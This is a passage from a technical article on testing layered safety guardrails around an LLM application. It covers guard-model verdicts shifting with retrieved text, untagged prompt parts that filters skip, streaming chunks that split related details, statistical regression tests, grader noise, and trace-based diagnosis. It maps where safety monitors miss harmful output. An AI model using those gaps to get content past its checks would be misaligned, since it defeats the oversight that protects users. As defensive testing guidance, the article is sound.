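The pattern was different for 1,569 safe queries, where adding passages changed about 14% of input verdicts but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms and hides some harmful requests. A team that moved its input check and checked only the false-refusal rate might conclude that the move had helped.

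A guard model's stability as an input check poorly predicted its stability as an output check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable input check and the least stable output check. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the three Llama Guards on inputs and the most stable on outputs. The stability of an output check also varied with the LLM that wrote the replies. A team that uses one guard model for both checks therefore needs to test it in both positions, with inputs in the application's own format, and repeat the output test when it changes the main model.

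She and her colleagues also tried telling the guard models to ignore any retrieved documents. This reduced the number of changed verdicts for all five output checks and three of the five input checks. But for four of the input checks, a larger share of the remaining changes were from right to wrong. Keeping the documents out of the guard model's input would avoid the problem, but then that check couldn't catch anything harmful in them.

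### Text that a check never receives

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' platform for building applications on AI models, lets developers tag the parts of a prompt that its guardrails should inspect, such as the user's question. The guardrails ignore everything outside the tags, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. AWS suggests leaving system prompts, conversation history and search results from trusted sources untagged, which reduces cost and delay because the guardrails process less text.

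If a prompt has no tags, the guardrails inspect all of it, except for the prompt-attack filter, which requires tags. Suppose a developer accidentally deletes the tags while tidying the HR assistant's prompt template. This edit affects several layers, even though the guardrail's settings haven't changed. Most filters now receive the handbook passages as well as the question, so their verdicts may shift in the way that She and colleagues found. The prompt-attack filter no longer has the tags it needs.

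A component test could easily miss this fault. AWS lets developers send text straight to a guardrail without calling the main model, which is convenient for testing but bypasses the application's prompt template. A test run this way would pass before and after the edit. To detect the fault, the team would have to test the prompt that the template produces.

Switching to a different API can cause similar trouble. The tags work with two of Bedrock's APIs for calling a model, but its Converse API uses a separate setting to mark the text for inspection. If a developer switches to Converse and copies the old template without adding that setting, the guardrail may no longer inspect the parts the team intended.

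What counts as trusted text can change too. The HR assistant's developers might reasonably leave an official handbook untagged. If the company later adds a wiki that all employees can edit, the same template would exempt anything employees write there, and every layer would still pass its own tests.

Conversation history is harder to leave out safely, because the meaning of a message often depends on what came before. AWS reasons that earlier messages may already have gone through the guardrails, so the application may need to check only the latest one. But if an employee asks for a colleague's salary, gets a refusal, and then writes "Just give me a rough range", the second message looks harmless by itself. An input check could also wrongly flag a harmless message, such as "Does touching count?" from the employee with the harassment complaint, if it doesn't see her earlier question about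 the company's policy.

A test set of single messages would not reveal either problem. The team needs some conversations in which only the context makes the latest message harmful, and others in which only the context makes it harmless. If the team uses OpenAI's evaluation tool, it should choose the conversation setting that matches the live application.

A default setting can leave out a check. Kong makes a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI models. Its *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* has a setting for whether Bedrock's guardrails check inputs, outputs or both. The default is inputs only. A company could configure a rule for replies in Bedrock and test it successfully there, but the gateway wouldn't send replies to Bedrock for checking until someone changed the setting. Documentation like this shows that such mismatches are possible, but not how often companies make them.

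### Streaming

Many applications stream a reply, showing the beginning while the main model is still writing the rest. Streaming changes what an output check receives and what it can prevent.

In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default is to check a reply in chunks of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), each with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context. For a reply of 450 tokens, the output rails would receive:

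| Check | Tokens that the output rails receive | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | 1–200 |
| 2 | 151–400 | 201–400 |
| 3 | 351–450 | 401–450 |

Suppose the reply names an employee at token 20 and gives her salary at token 420. No check receives both. An output rail that would correctly block the complete reply might allow every chunk, because the name and the salary are each harmless alone. A component test on complete replies would therefore measure the rail on a task it doesn't perform in the application.

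The timing of output checks can also change the leak rate, even if every verdict stays the same. By default, NeMo sends each chunk to the user before the output rails check it. If a rail then blocks the chunk, the stream ends with an error, but the user has already received the text. With `stream_first: False`, the rails check each chunk before NeMo sends it, which delays every chunk but keeps blocked ones from reaching the user.

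By default, Bedrock's guardrails hold back each part of a reply until they have checked it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. They also have an asynchronous mode. NeMo has the opposite default, so a company that moved from Bedrock to NeMo and kept the defaults could start showing users text that its old set-up would have withheld.

NeMo's `TestChat` won't detect these problems, because its reply check never uses the streaming path. NVIDIA instructs developers to test streaming by calling the streaming function directly and collecting the pieces. If the configuration has output rails, developers must also enable streaming for those rails, or the call fails.

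NVIDIA's sample streaming test joins the pieces and checks that they form the expected sentence. The sample reply is only two words long, so it fits in one chunk and can't reveal a problem at a chunk boundary. A safety test also needs a scripted reply of several hundred words, with related details far apart. For replies that the rail should block, the test should also check what arrived before the error, because an end-to-end test that recorded only the error would count the salary disclosure as a successful block.

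### Improvements that make the system worse

An improvement to one layer can also cause trouble, and the company running the application may not have chosen to make it. AWS notes in *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* that it periodically updates the models behind its filters and that the updates apply automatically. It makes these updates to improve safety, but it can't test them inside each customer's application.

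Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied systems in which one machine-learning model supplies input to another. They call an update a *self-defeating improvement* if the upstream model gets better on its own test but a downstream model gets worse, even after retraining. In symbols, this happens when

error(v′) ≤ error(v), but error(w′) > error(w)

where v is the upstream model, v′ is its replacement, w is the downstream model, and w′ is the downstream model retrained on the new inputs. The test set for each model stays the same.

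They divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

- *Upstream error* arises when the upstream output lacks information that the downstream task needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which would harm a later model that identifies breeds.
- *Approximation error* arises when the information is there but the downstream model is too simple to use it.
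- *Estimation error* arises when the downstream model could use the information but has too few training examples to learn how.

An update can reduce one part and increase another by more.

When two upstream models feed a third, improving one of them can also make the whole system worse. Their errors may have been cancelling out, so correcting one model exposes the other's errors. Or the improved model may become so similar to the other that the system loses information only the old version supplied. Replacing Yang's rules with Haiku in front of Opus would have a similar effect.

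Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a system that might be part of a self-driving car. An upstream model estimated depth from a pair of camera images, and downstream models used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. When they changed how they trained the depth model, its average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors on the new output and scored two designs of each by average precision, where higher is better.

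| Detector | With the old depth model | With the improved depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, second design | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars were relatively far away. The improvement in average error came from close range, which mattered less for detecting cars.

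That can't explain the result for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres. The researchers suspected that poorer data on distant pedestrians had made training harder. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved depth model raised the first design's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and the second's from 44.1 to 46.1. The downstream detectors could benefit from the upstream improvement only after their training changed.

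This experiment used vision models, so it shows that self-defeating improvements can occur in a realistic system, but not how common they are among guardrails. Teams that use guardrails may be more exposed in one respect, because a company that buys a guard model may be unable to retrain it when another layer changes. Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors after each upstream change.

A better document search could make the HR assistant's output check less reliable if that check receives the retrieved passages. The search would supply more relevant handbook passages, which would help the main model answer. But in the experiments by She and colleagues, relevant passages changed the verdicts of four of the five output checks slightly more often than random passages did.

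Scores passed between layers are another likely source of trouble. Suppose the HR assistant sends a message to a slower, stricter check whenever a fast classifier scores it above 0.3. The company then installs a new classifier that ranks harmful messages above benign ones more reliably but gives every message a lower score. Many harmful messages that used to score 0.4 now score 0.2, so the stricter check never receives them. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating classifier outputs to reduce this effect. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm in both versions, the company can replace one with the other without changing what the threshold means.

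## Which tests notice a regression

Suppose the company replaces the HR assistant's output classifier, and the new version misses 50% of the harmful answers it receives, up from 25%. This increase in the conditional miss rate is a serious regression. For every 1,000 harmful requests, the main model still writes 20 harmful answers, but 10 of them now reach users instead of 5. The leak rate rises only from 0.5% to 1%, and the share of harmful requests that the assistant handles safely falls from 99.5% to 99%.

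The other layers mask the regression. The input classifier and the main model safely handle 980 of the 1,000 requests, so the output classifier has nothing harmful to catch in those cases. Running those 980 requests costs money but doesn't test whether the new classifier catches harmful answers.

### How many cases each test needs

A rise from 5 leaks to 10 could be luck, so the team needs enough cases to tell a real change from chance. By convention, a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the size that matters. The second figure is the test's *power*. If the team tests the two versions on separate random samples, each sample needs about

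n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the change and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate (for a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction), and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

For the end-to-end test, p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.01, so the team needs about 4,700 harmful requests per version. For the component test, they are 0.25 and 0.5, so the team needs only 58 harmful replies per version.

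Most of this difference is because only one harmful request in 50 produces a harmful answer for the classifier to judge. The rest is because the number of harmful answers varies by chance between samples. If the team records how many harmful answers reach the classifier and compares the miss rates for those answers, it needs 58 × 50 = 2,900 requests per version instead of 4,700.

Improving another layer makes the regression harder to detect end to end. If a safer main model wrote only 2 harmful answers per 1,000 requests, the same classifier fault would raise the leak rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. The team would then need about 47,000 requests per version for the end-to-end test, but still 58 replies for the component test.

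### Running the same cases through both versions

Regression tests usually run the same cases before and after a change, which makes them more sensitive than the formula suggests. The usual method for pass-or-fail results is *McNemar's test*, which counts only new failures and repairs. If the change made no overall difference, each is equally likely. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one. The test ignores the other 11. If the method made no overall difference, the chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one would be about 4%.

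In the HR example, suppose the new classifier misses the same five answers as the old one and five more. That is five new leaks and no repairs, so

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This p-value is the chance of a result at least this one-sided if the two versions were equally good. It is just above the usual 5% limit, so a team that applied the limit mechanically would approve a classifier that had doubled the number of leaks. A sixth new leak would have lowered p to 0.031.

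The result would be the same if the team had tested only the 20 harmful answers, because the other 980 requests gave no disagreements. The component test's advantage is that adding more harmful answers is cheap. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least six new misses and no repairs, the team needs the following numbers of cases:

| Design | End-to-end test | Component test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | About 4,700 requests per version | 58 replies per version |
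| Same cases for both versions | About 1,600 requests | 31 replies |

Pairing therefore cuts the number of end-to-end cases needed to about a third. The gain depends on how strongly the two versions' results are correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many cases as a paired one. Two versions of one application probably agree more often than two different models, so their gain could be larger.

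Some teams only care whether the application got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided McNemar's test for this purpose. It halves the p-value whenever new failures outnumber repairs, so the five new leaks would give 0.031 and raise an alarm. The result is valid if the team chooses the one-sided test before seeing the results.

Whichever test the team uses, a pass is weak evidence that nothing got worse. If the true leak rate has doubled, as in this example, a set of 1,000 requests has only a 38% chance of producing the six new leaks that a two-sided test requires, so the team would approve the worse classifier more often than not.

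These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Rewording 100 harmful requests ten times each produces 1,000 cases, but they provide less information than 1,000 separate requests because wordings of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Kotawala found a similar effect on another benchmark, when checking whether nine comparisons between neighbouring models had enough questions for a reliable ranking. Four had too few when every question was treated as independent, and this rose to six when the calculation allowed for similarities within each subject.

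### What the main model leaves for an output filter

The HR figures are invented, but a published comparison shows the same masking. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells products for protecting AI systems, tested the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. The comparison used the same main model on all three platforms and set every filter to its strictest level. Its 123 harmful prompts came from a public benchmark, and each had already got past some model's safeguards.

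In one experiment, Unit 42 turned the input filters off to see what the output filters would catch. The main model refused 109 of the 123 prompts by itself, which left 14 for the output filters.

| Platform | Refused by the main model | Stopped by the output filter | Harmful replies delivered | Output filter's conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| 2 | 109 | 13 | 1 | 7% |
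| 3 | 109 | 8 | 6 | 43% |

The platforms look similar when measured end to end, handling 95% to 99% of harmful prompts safely. Their conditional miss rates differ much more, but each comes from only 14 replies. Even the gap between missing 1 of 14 and missing 6 of 14 could be due to chance (p is about 0.08 if the samples are independent). A company that moved from Platform 2 to Platform 3 might be getting a much worse output filter, but 123 prompts would not be enough to confirm it.

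The masking was stronger when the input filters came first. Unit 42 reports that the output filters then caught two harmful replies on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. On Platform 3, the input filter blocked 114 prompts and the main model gave no harmful replies to the other nine, so removing the output filter would not have changed the result.

The study gives two different counts of the prompts that Platform 1's input filter missed (51 in one place, and 58 by subtraction in another), and newer models and filters may behave differently. Unit 42's employer benefits commercially from evidence that built-in filters have gaps, but this gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate how often the main model refused, which is the finding that matters here.

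### Why a hidden regression still matters

A company might accept the worse output classifier because only five more harmful answers per 1,000 requests reach users. The drawback becomes clearer when another layer weakens. For example, the company might later adopt a main model that gives harmful answers to 60 of the 100 requests it receives, instead of 20.

| Output classifier | Leaks with the current main model | Leaks with the less careful main model |
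|---|---|---|
| Old version, misses 25% | 5 | 15 |
| New version, misses 50% | 10 | 30 |

Leaks would rise from 10 to 30 on the day of the switch, and the team would naturally blame the main model. But the old classifier would have stopped 15 of those 30 leaks. By then, the team may have deleted the old classifier or forgotten that it was better.

New attacks or a supplier's automatic update could weaken another layer in the same way, even if the company changes nothing. A component test would have revealed the weak output classifier before anyone relied on it.

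### When a component test uses the wrong replies

The component test's sample of 58 is enough if the old classifier misses 25% of the replies in the test set and the new one misses 50%. The rates may differ in the test set, because these are for replies that reach the classifier in the application, after an input classifier and a main model have dealt with the easier requests. Harmful replies from a public dataset may be more blatant. If the old classifier missed 2% of them and the new one 4%, the team would need over 1,100 replies per version to detect the difference, and might reasonably conclude that a rise of two points didn't matter.

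The test set may also lack the kind of reply on which the classifier got worse. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic judges, including Llama Guard 4, on replies with known labels. GPT-4o-mini, in the condition that misled it most, wrongly changed its verdict on 39% of one model's harmful replies but only 8% of another's. Llama Guard 4's errors in its worst condition were spread fairly evenly across the models that wrote the replies but not across topics. It misjudged about a third of the replies about privacy and disinformation and none about malware and hacking, so a team that tested it only on malware would have missed the problem.

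A component test therefore needs some harmful replies from the application itself, which the team can collect from past end-to-end runs and replay. The team should report results on these replies separately, because a large and easy public set could otherwise hide a drop in performance on the few realistic cases.

### Alarms when nothing has got worse

A test case can also appear to get worse when the application hasn't changed, because replies vary between runs, and so do the labels that an LLM grader gives them.

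Turning off random sampling doesn't entirely prevent this. With *greedy decoding*, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so in theory it should give the same reply to the same prompt. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 greedy runs and found that 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. Where the two responses differed, they were typically identical for the first 448 characters. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that when two tokens are almost equally probable, tiny rounding differences can change which one the model chooses, and the rounding depends on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time.

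Many of these differences are harmless rewordings. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon counted changes in whether an answer was correct. They ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with the same set-up, and 1.3% of the scores changed. Switching to different hardware or serving software, which in theory shouldn't affect the answers, changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of the scores. Overall accuracy barely changed, because about as many answers improved as got worse.

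Graders also add noise, because they can label the same reply differently from one run to the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same grading prompt twice to the same version of an LLM grader, with its temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. Across 6,474 such pairs, the grader changed its score in 17.6% and its verdict on whether the response was harmful in 4.7%. At the second rate, 47 labels in 1,000 would change between two runs with identical replies, far more than the five real new leaks in the HR example. The rate would probably be lower for the HR assistant, because most of its replies are plain refusals that are easy to grade. Zhou and colleagues found that LLM judges disagreed with themselves over three attempts at rates from 0.3% to 4.8%, so even the most consistent judge would change a few labels in 1,000.

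If this noise is balanced, it usually hides a real regression rather than producing a false one. Suppose random variation adds three new leaks and three repairs to the five real new leaks. The total number of leaks still rises from 5 to 10, but McNemar's test now compares eight new leaks with three repairs, and p rises from 0.0625 to 0.23.

False alarms are more likely with a cruder rule, such as rejecting any update that changes more than 5% of the results. Kübler and colleagues tested this rule on faster versions of Llama 3.1 8B that store numbers less precisely. One version changed 8.7% of the scores without lowering overall accuracy, so the rule would have rejected it needlessly. Another changed 9.0%, but its accuracy had clearly fallen, by 0.8 points. A rule that tolerated falls of up to two points would have approved it. The paired test distinguished the two versions because it compares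 how many results got worse with how many got better.

For the same reason, comparing replies word for word is a poor regression test for a live LLM. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) recommends scoring what a reply means instead, and adds that the team must then monitor the scorer for consistency and bias.

### Repeated runs

McNemar's test doesn't show whether a particular new leak would happen again. It treats each result as fixed, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. To measure that, the team has to run the cases again.

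In the HR example, the team should re-run each of the five newly leaking requests several times with both the old and the new classifier. If they leak every time with the new one and never with the old one, those five cases are real regressions, even though p is 0.0625. The p-value is for testing whether the leak rate has risen over all requests of the kind in the test set, and the team can fix five confirmed failures before knowing whether it has.

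Re-running only the new failures can miss other changes. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of a small Llama model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but accuracy reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably fell on 10.3%. A single greedy run of each version missed 42% of these reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it showed were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would have given fairly reliable results. The percentages may not apply to guardrails, because the study used exam questions rather than safety decisions.

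Running the old version twice also helps, because the difference between the two runs shows how much noise to expect when nothing changes. Two runs may not be enough to measure that noise well, though. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the correlation between repeated attacks on an unprotected model as a baseline, and on Llama 2 a conclusion that looked clear after two runs disappeared after the third. The first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, but their correlations with the third were 0.24 and 0.17.

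How the team should combine repeated runs depends on what varied between them. If a grader gives different verdicts on the same reply, a majority vote makes sense because only one verdict is correct. If the main model gives different replies, users could receive any of them, so the team should record how often a harmful answer gets through. When that happens in one run out of three, a majority vote would record the request as safe, although about a third of users who sent it would get a harmful answer.

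### Fixed graders and human checks

If the team changes its grader between the two tests, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the application or the grader. Zhou and colleagues found that all eight of their judges, one of which was a simple keyword rule, agreed on only 55.5% of replies. Changing the grading prompt while keeping the same LLM also changed some verdicts substantially. The team should therefore use the same grader model version, prompt and settings for both tests. If it has to replace the grader, it should save the old replies and regrade them with the new one.

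Alotaibi and Ahmed reduced grader noise in two further ways. They stored each verdict with the exact text it applied to, so identical responses always got the same label, and they graded each distinct response five times and took the majority verdict. Harder judgements need more votes. In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges repeatedly chose the better of two good answers, and it took 11 votes for the majority to match the result of 50 votes 95% of the time. Those comparisons of general quality were deliberately close, so deciding whether a reply discloses a salary should usually take fewer votes.

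Graders can also refuse to grade. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader from another developer classified 167 of those 240 as harmful. Counting the refusals as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers. A regression test should record "no verdict" as a separate result. Otherwise, a new version could appear to have improved because its replies are so harmful that the grader refuses to judge them.

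As NVIDIA advises, people should label more than the replies on which the grader is inconsistent, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show why. One of the two labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts:

| Responses | Number labelled | Agreement with the automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's five votes were split | 341 | 56% |
| Grader declined, second grader decided | 197 | 77% |
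| Grader's five votes were unanimous | 80 | 79% |

The split votes were little better than guesses. But the person also disagreed with about a fifth of the unanimous verdicts, and checking only the split votes would have missed these disagreements. The person judged 494 of the 618 responses harmful, compared with 402 for the automatic labels, so the automatic labels made the safeguards look better than they were. When the person saw the same responses again, they repeated 93% of their earlier labels. These results rely on one person's judgement, and the sample over-represented difficult cases, so the error rates for ordinary replies are probably lower.

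For the HR assistant, people could check every apparent new leak and every apparent repair, because there would be only a few of each. They should also check a random sample of replies that the grader labelled safe in both versions, in case both contain leaks the grader can't recognise. Ideally, the checkers wouldn't know which version produced each reply.

### Separate limits for leaks and false refusals

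A team also has to decide in advance which results will stop a release. Each rate needs its own limit, because a fall in false refusals can offset a rise in leaks in a combined score.

The two rates also require different numbers of test cases. If each version is tested on a separate sample, detecting a doubling of false refusals from 5% to 10% takes about 435 benign requests per version, while detecting a doubling of leaks from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 harmful requests per version. With 500 of each, a team would have a good test for false refusals but a poor one for leaks.

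A limit on a rate should allow for sample size. If the company will accept a leak rate of up to 1%, 5 leaks in 1,000 requests aren't quite enough to show that the assistant meets the limit. The observed rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.05%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With no leaks, 300 requests would be enough.

Some failures are too serious to judge by their rate. A company could decide that one confirmed disclosure of medical records stops the release. The team should confirm the failure by repeating the run and having a person read the reply, because a rule this strict would block many harmless updates if applied to noisy labels.

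More limits mean more false alarms. If a team tests ten categories of harm separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40% when the categories are independent. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to reach a single decision from several test sets:

- Pooling all the cases works best when a change affects most of the sets.
- Looking at the set with the largest fall, and calculating how large that fall would be by chance, works best when only one set is affected.
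- Combining the p-values from all the sets is a compromise between the two.

The second is probably the most useful for a guardrail update, because a new classifier may get worse on one kind of harm and stay the same on the rest.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by dropping cases that hardly ever change. They ran a model ten times, with a little randomness, on 12,032 exam questions and removed the 5,604 whose result was the same every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the changes in two later tests. Dropping cases is riskier for guardrails, because the requests that never leak are often the ones that several layers would stop. Without them, a test might miss the failure of several layers at once. A company could run the shorter set after every small edit and the full set before a release.

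Testers should compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one. Five updates that each add one leak per 1,000 requests would double the HR assistant's leak rate, but a test of 1,000 requests would be unlikely to detect any one of these increases.

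## Finding the layer that caused a regression

An end-to-end test can show that the HR assistant got worse without showing which layer to fix. A component test points to one layer, but only if the fault appears on the inputs that the team chose for it. The third option is to run the whole application and record each layer's input, verdict, version and settings. The team still judges the run by what the user would receive, and if the result is wrong, the team can use the record to check what each layer did.

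### Why the reply doesn't identify the layer

Suppose the employee with the harassment complaint now gets the reply "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference* lists this as the default text that NeMo Guardrails returns when a rail blocks a message, but a main model could easily write the same sentence. The cause may be an overcautious input rail, an output rail that blocked a good answer, or the main model's own training, and each needs a different fix.

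Tests on harmful requests have the same gap, because the judge in NVIDIA's evaluation method assesses only the final reply. If an update breaks the input rail and the main model refuses the same requests instead, the test results stay the same.

NeMo Guardrails has two engines. LLMRails runs every kind of rail, while IORails runs only input, output and tool rails. When a rail crashes on IORails, the user gets an internal-error message, which a judge might count as a successful refusal.

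### What NeMo Guardrails records

The toolkit's `explain()` method summarizes the last reply by listing the LLM calls and showing the conversation in Colang, the toolkit's language for writing rails. In NVIDIA's example, the user's "Hello!" appears with the label "express greeting", so a developer can see how the dialogue rails interpreted the message.

The `log` option is more useful for regression testing because it returns structured data with every reply. According to NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses*, the log lists each rail that ran and its actions, with each action's return value and duration. It also includes the prompt and completion of each LLM call. In NVIDIA's sample, one request led to five LLM calls, which checked the input, labelled the user's intent, chose the next step, wrote the reply and checked the output.

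To find what refused a request, a developer looks for a rail whose `stop` field is true. On IORails, another field distinguishes a crash from a deliberate block. If no rail stopped the request, the developer can read the main model's completion in the log to see whether the model itself refused.

IORails doesn't support `explain()`, and the `log` option isn't available for streamed replies or for configurations in version 2 of Colang. A company that streams its replies could use the toolkit's separate tracing feature, which NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* recommends for following a request through its rails and LLM calls.

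The log also has no dedicated field for the version of the configuration files or for a classifier's threshold, so the team has to save those itself. Each item in a trace helps with a different kind of fault:

| Item to record | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact text each layer received | A prompt template that no longer marks the user's question for checking |
| The guard model's raw output and the verdict the rail read from it | Code that misreads a correct verdict |
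| The score and the threshold | A new classifier that gives every message a lower score |
| The model version that answered | A supplier's unannounced update |

### A model version that nobody requested

The last item is needed even if the configuration already names a model, as Yang's study of rules and LLM judges shows. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for all 112 batches of actions, but an older version, Opus 4.8, completed 50 of them. In 12 of the 50, the switch followed a refusal, and in two more the transcript showed a change of version. In the other 36, the only sign of the switch was the field that recorded which model served each call.

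The switches also weren't spread evenly across the three sets. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud services set, but only 50% and 32% in the other two. Without the field, Yang could have mistaken a difference between two versions of Opus for a difference between two kinds of action.

Yang had planned to base the main analysis on the version that answered most often, assuming that switches would be rare. That rule would have discarded half of the harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported results for each version separately. The GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts came from an older collection without this field, so nobody can tell whether that judge also switched versions.

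Switching a layer to a different model version can change its results a great deal. With "review" counted as a catch, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but wrongly flagged 76. A company whose supplier switched from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would see a large regression in leaks, and the reverse switch would cause a large regression in false refusals.

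A trace needs the full prompt as well as the model version. An earlier set of verdicts, which its operator also recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6, had 6 false alarms, compared with 76 in the later set. Both sets covered the same actions, but the instructions and the submission method had changed.

### Tracing one wrong refusal to its cause

Suppose the company has updated both the handbook search and the output classifier, and the harassment question now gets a refusal. The team should first re-run the question several times with the old and new versions, because replies vary between runs. If the refusal is consistent, the team can compare a trace from each version and look for the first difference.

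| Step | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Allowed the question | Allowed the question |
| Handbook search | Found the complaints procedure | Found the procedure and a list of examples of harassment |
| Main model | Explained the procedure | Explained the procedure and quoted the examples |
| Output classifier | Allowed the reply | Blocked the reply |

The first difference is in the search results, and the block came from the output classifier, but this doesn't settle the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing and running AI coding systems, warns that even a complete record of a failed run may fit several explanations. Here, the new classifier might be stricter, or the old one might have blocked the quoted examples too.

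The team can separate these explanations by replaying recorded text. It already knows that the old classifier allowed the old reply and the new classifier blocked the new reply, so it runs the new classifier on the old reply and the old classifier on the new reply.

| New classifier on the old reply | Old classifier on the new reply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Allows | The change of classifier is enough to cause the refusal |
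| Allows | Blocks | The change in the reply is enough |
| Blocks | Blocks | Either change is enough |
| Allows | Allows | The refusal requires both changes |

If the result matches the second row, the team looks one layer back to find out why the reply changed. The main model and its settings are the same as before, but its prompt now includes the list of examples, so the search is the likely cause. The team can test this by restoring the old search in the updated application and asking the question again several times. If the employee gets her answer, the new search caused the refusal.

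Letting the output classifier allow quotations from the handbook might be a better fix than keeping the old search, because the examples may be useful to employees.

### Replaying a layer faithfully

A replay is informative only if the layer receives the same input as in the original run. NeMo's LLMRails engine can run the output rails alone on a stored reply. NVIDIA's example does this with an empty user message. An empty message is fine for a rail that reads only the reply, but a guard model such as Llama Guard may also read the request, so the team should supply the recorded message.

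Selecting a single rail can also go wrong. IORails lets a developer list the rails to run by name, but on LLMRails any list of names turns on all the rails of that type, although an example in the toolkit's source code suggests otherwise. A developer who thinks she is replaying one output rail may therefore get a verdict from another. On IORails, generation always calls the main model, so the team should use the separate `check()` method to test stored text.

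The main model is the hardest layer to replay, because the same prompt can produce different replies. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats the model call as the one part of a run that a developer can't reliably repeat. Shah's tool records the model's output and reports how often a replay leads to the same action. In Shah's tests, a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly, but hosted models usually run on hardware that also handles other users' requests.

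Re-running an early step also re-runs every later step, so a different outcome may not be due to the swap. Suppose the team swaps the input classifier, both versions allow a request, and the main model happens to write a safer reply the second time. The swap then appears to have fixed the leak, even though it had no effect on the reply. Shah handles this by looking for the last step at which a new attempt still changes the outcome. A simpler option for a guardrails team is to reuse the recorded reply whenever a swap leaves the main model's prompt unchanged, and re-run only the later layers.

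### What early blocking leaves out of the trace

An ordinary trace ends at the layer that blocks the request. In the HR example, the old input classifier stopped 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so those 900 traces contain no reply from the main model and no verdict from the output classifier.

These gaps matter as soon as the input classifier changes. Suppose a new version lets 180 requests through, including the original 100. The old traces can't show what the other layers would have done with the extra 80.

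As with joint miss rates, the solution is to record the input classifier's verdict without enforcing it, so that the later layers still run. If the team also records the new classifiers' verdicts on the same text, it can work out the leaks for every combination of old and new versions. A request leaks if the combination's input classifier allows it, the reply is harmful, and the combination's output classifier allows the reply.

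This method also prevents random changes in the main model's wording from affecting the comparison, because all the combinations share the same replies. To compare two input classifiers, the team needs replies only to the requests that at least one of them allows. Generating replies to all 1,000 requests costs more, but the team can reuse them to test the next input classifier.

This method works only for layers that allow or block. If a layer alters the text, for example by masking phone numbers, the team has to run each version separately.

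NeMo Guardrails can't yet report which rails were triggered without acting on them. The introductory notes in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemoguardrails.rails.llm.options* describe an option, `enforce`, that would do this, but further down the option is disabled, with a reminder to add support for it. Until NVIDIA adds that support, a team can turn off the input rails to collect the replies, then run the input rails separately on the same messages. If there are several output rails, the team should also test each one separately on the stored replies, because one rail's block may prevent the next from running.

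Nobody outside the test should receive the replies from these runs. If the assistant can use tools, the team should also replace the tools with harmless stand-ins. Otherwise, a request that the input classifier would normally stop might change a real employee's record.

### When two layers change at once

The harassment example had one cause. Now suppose the company replaces both the input classifier and the output classifier, and leaks rise from 5 to 18 per 1,000 harmful requests. The team tests all four combinations:

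| Input classifier | Output classifier | Leaks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
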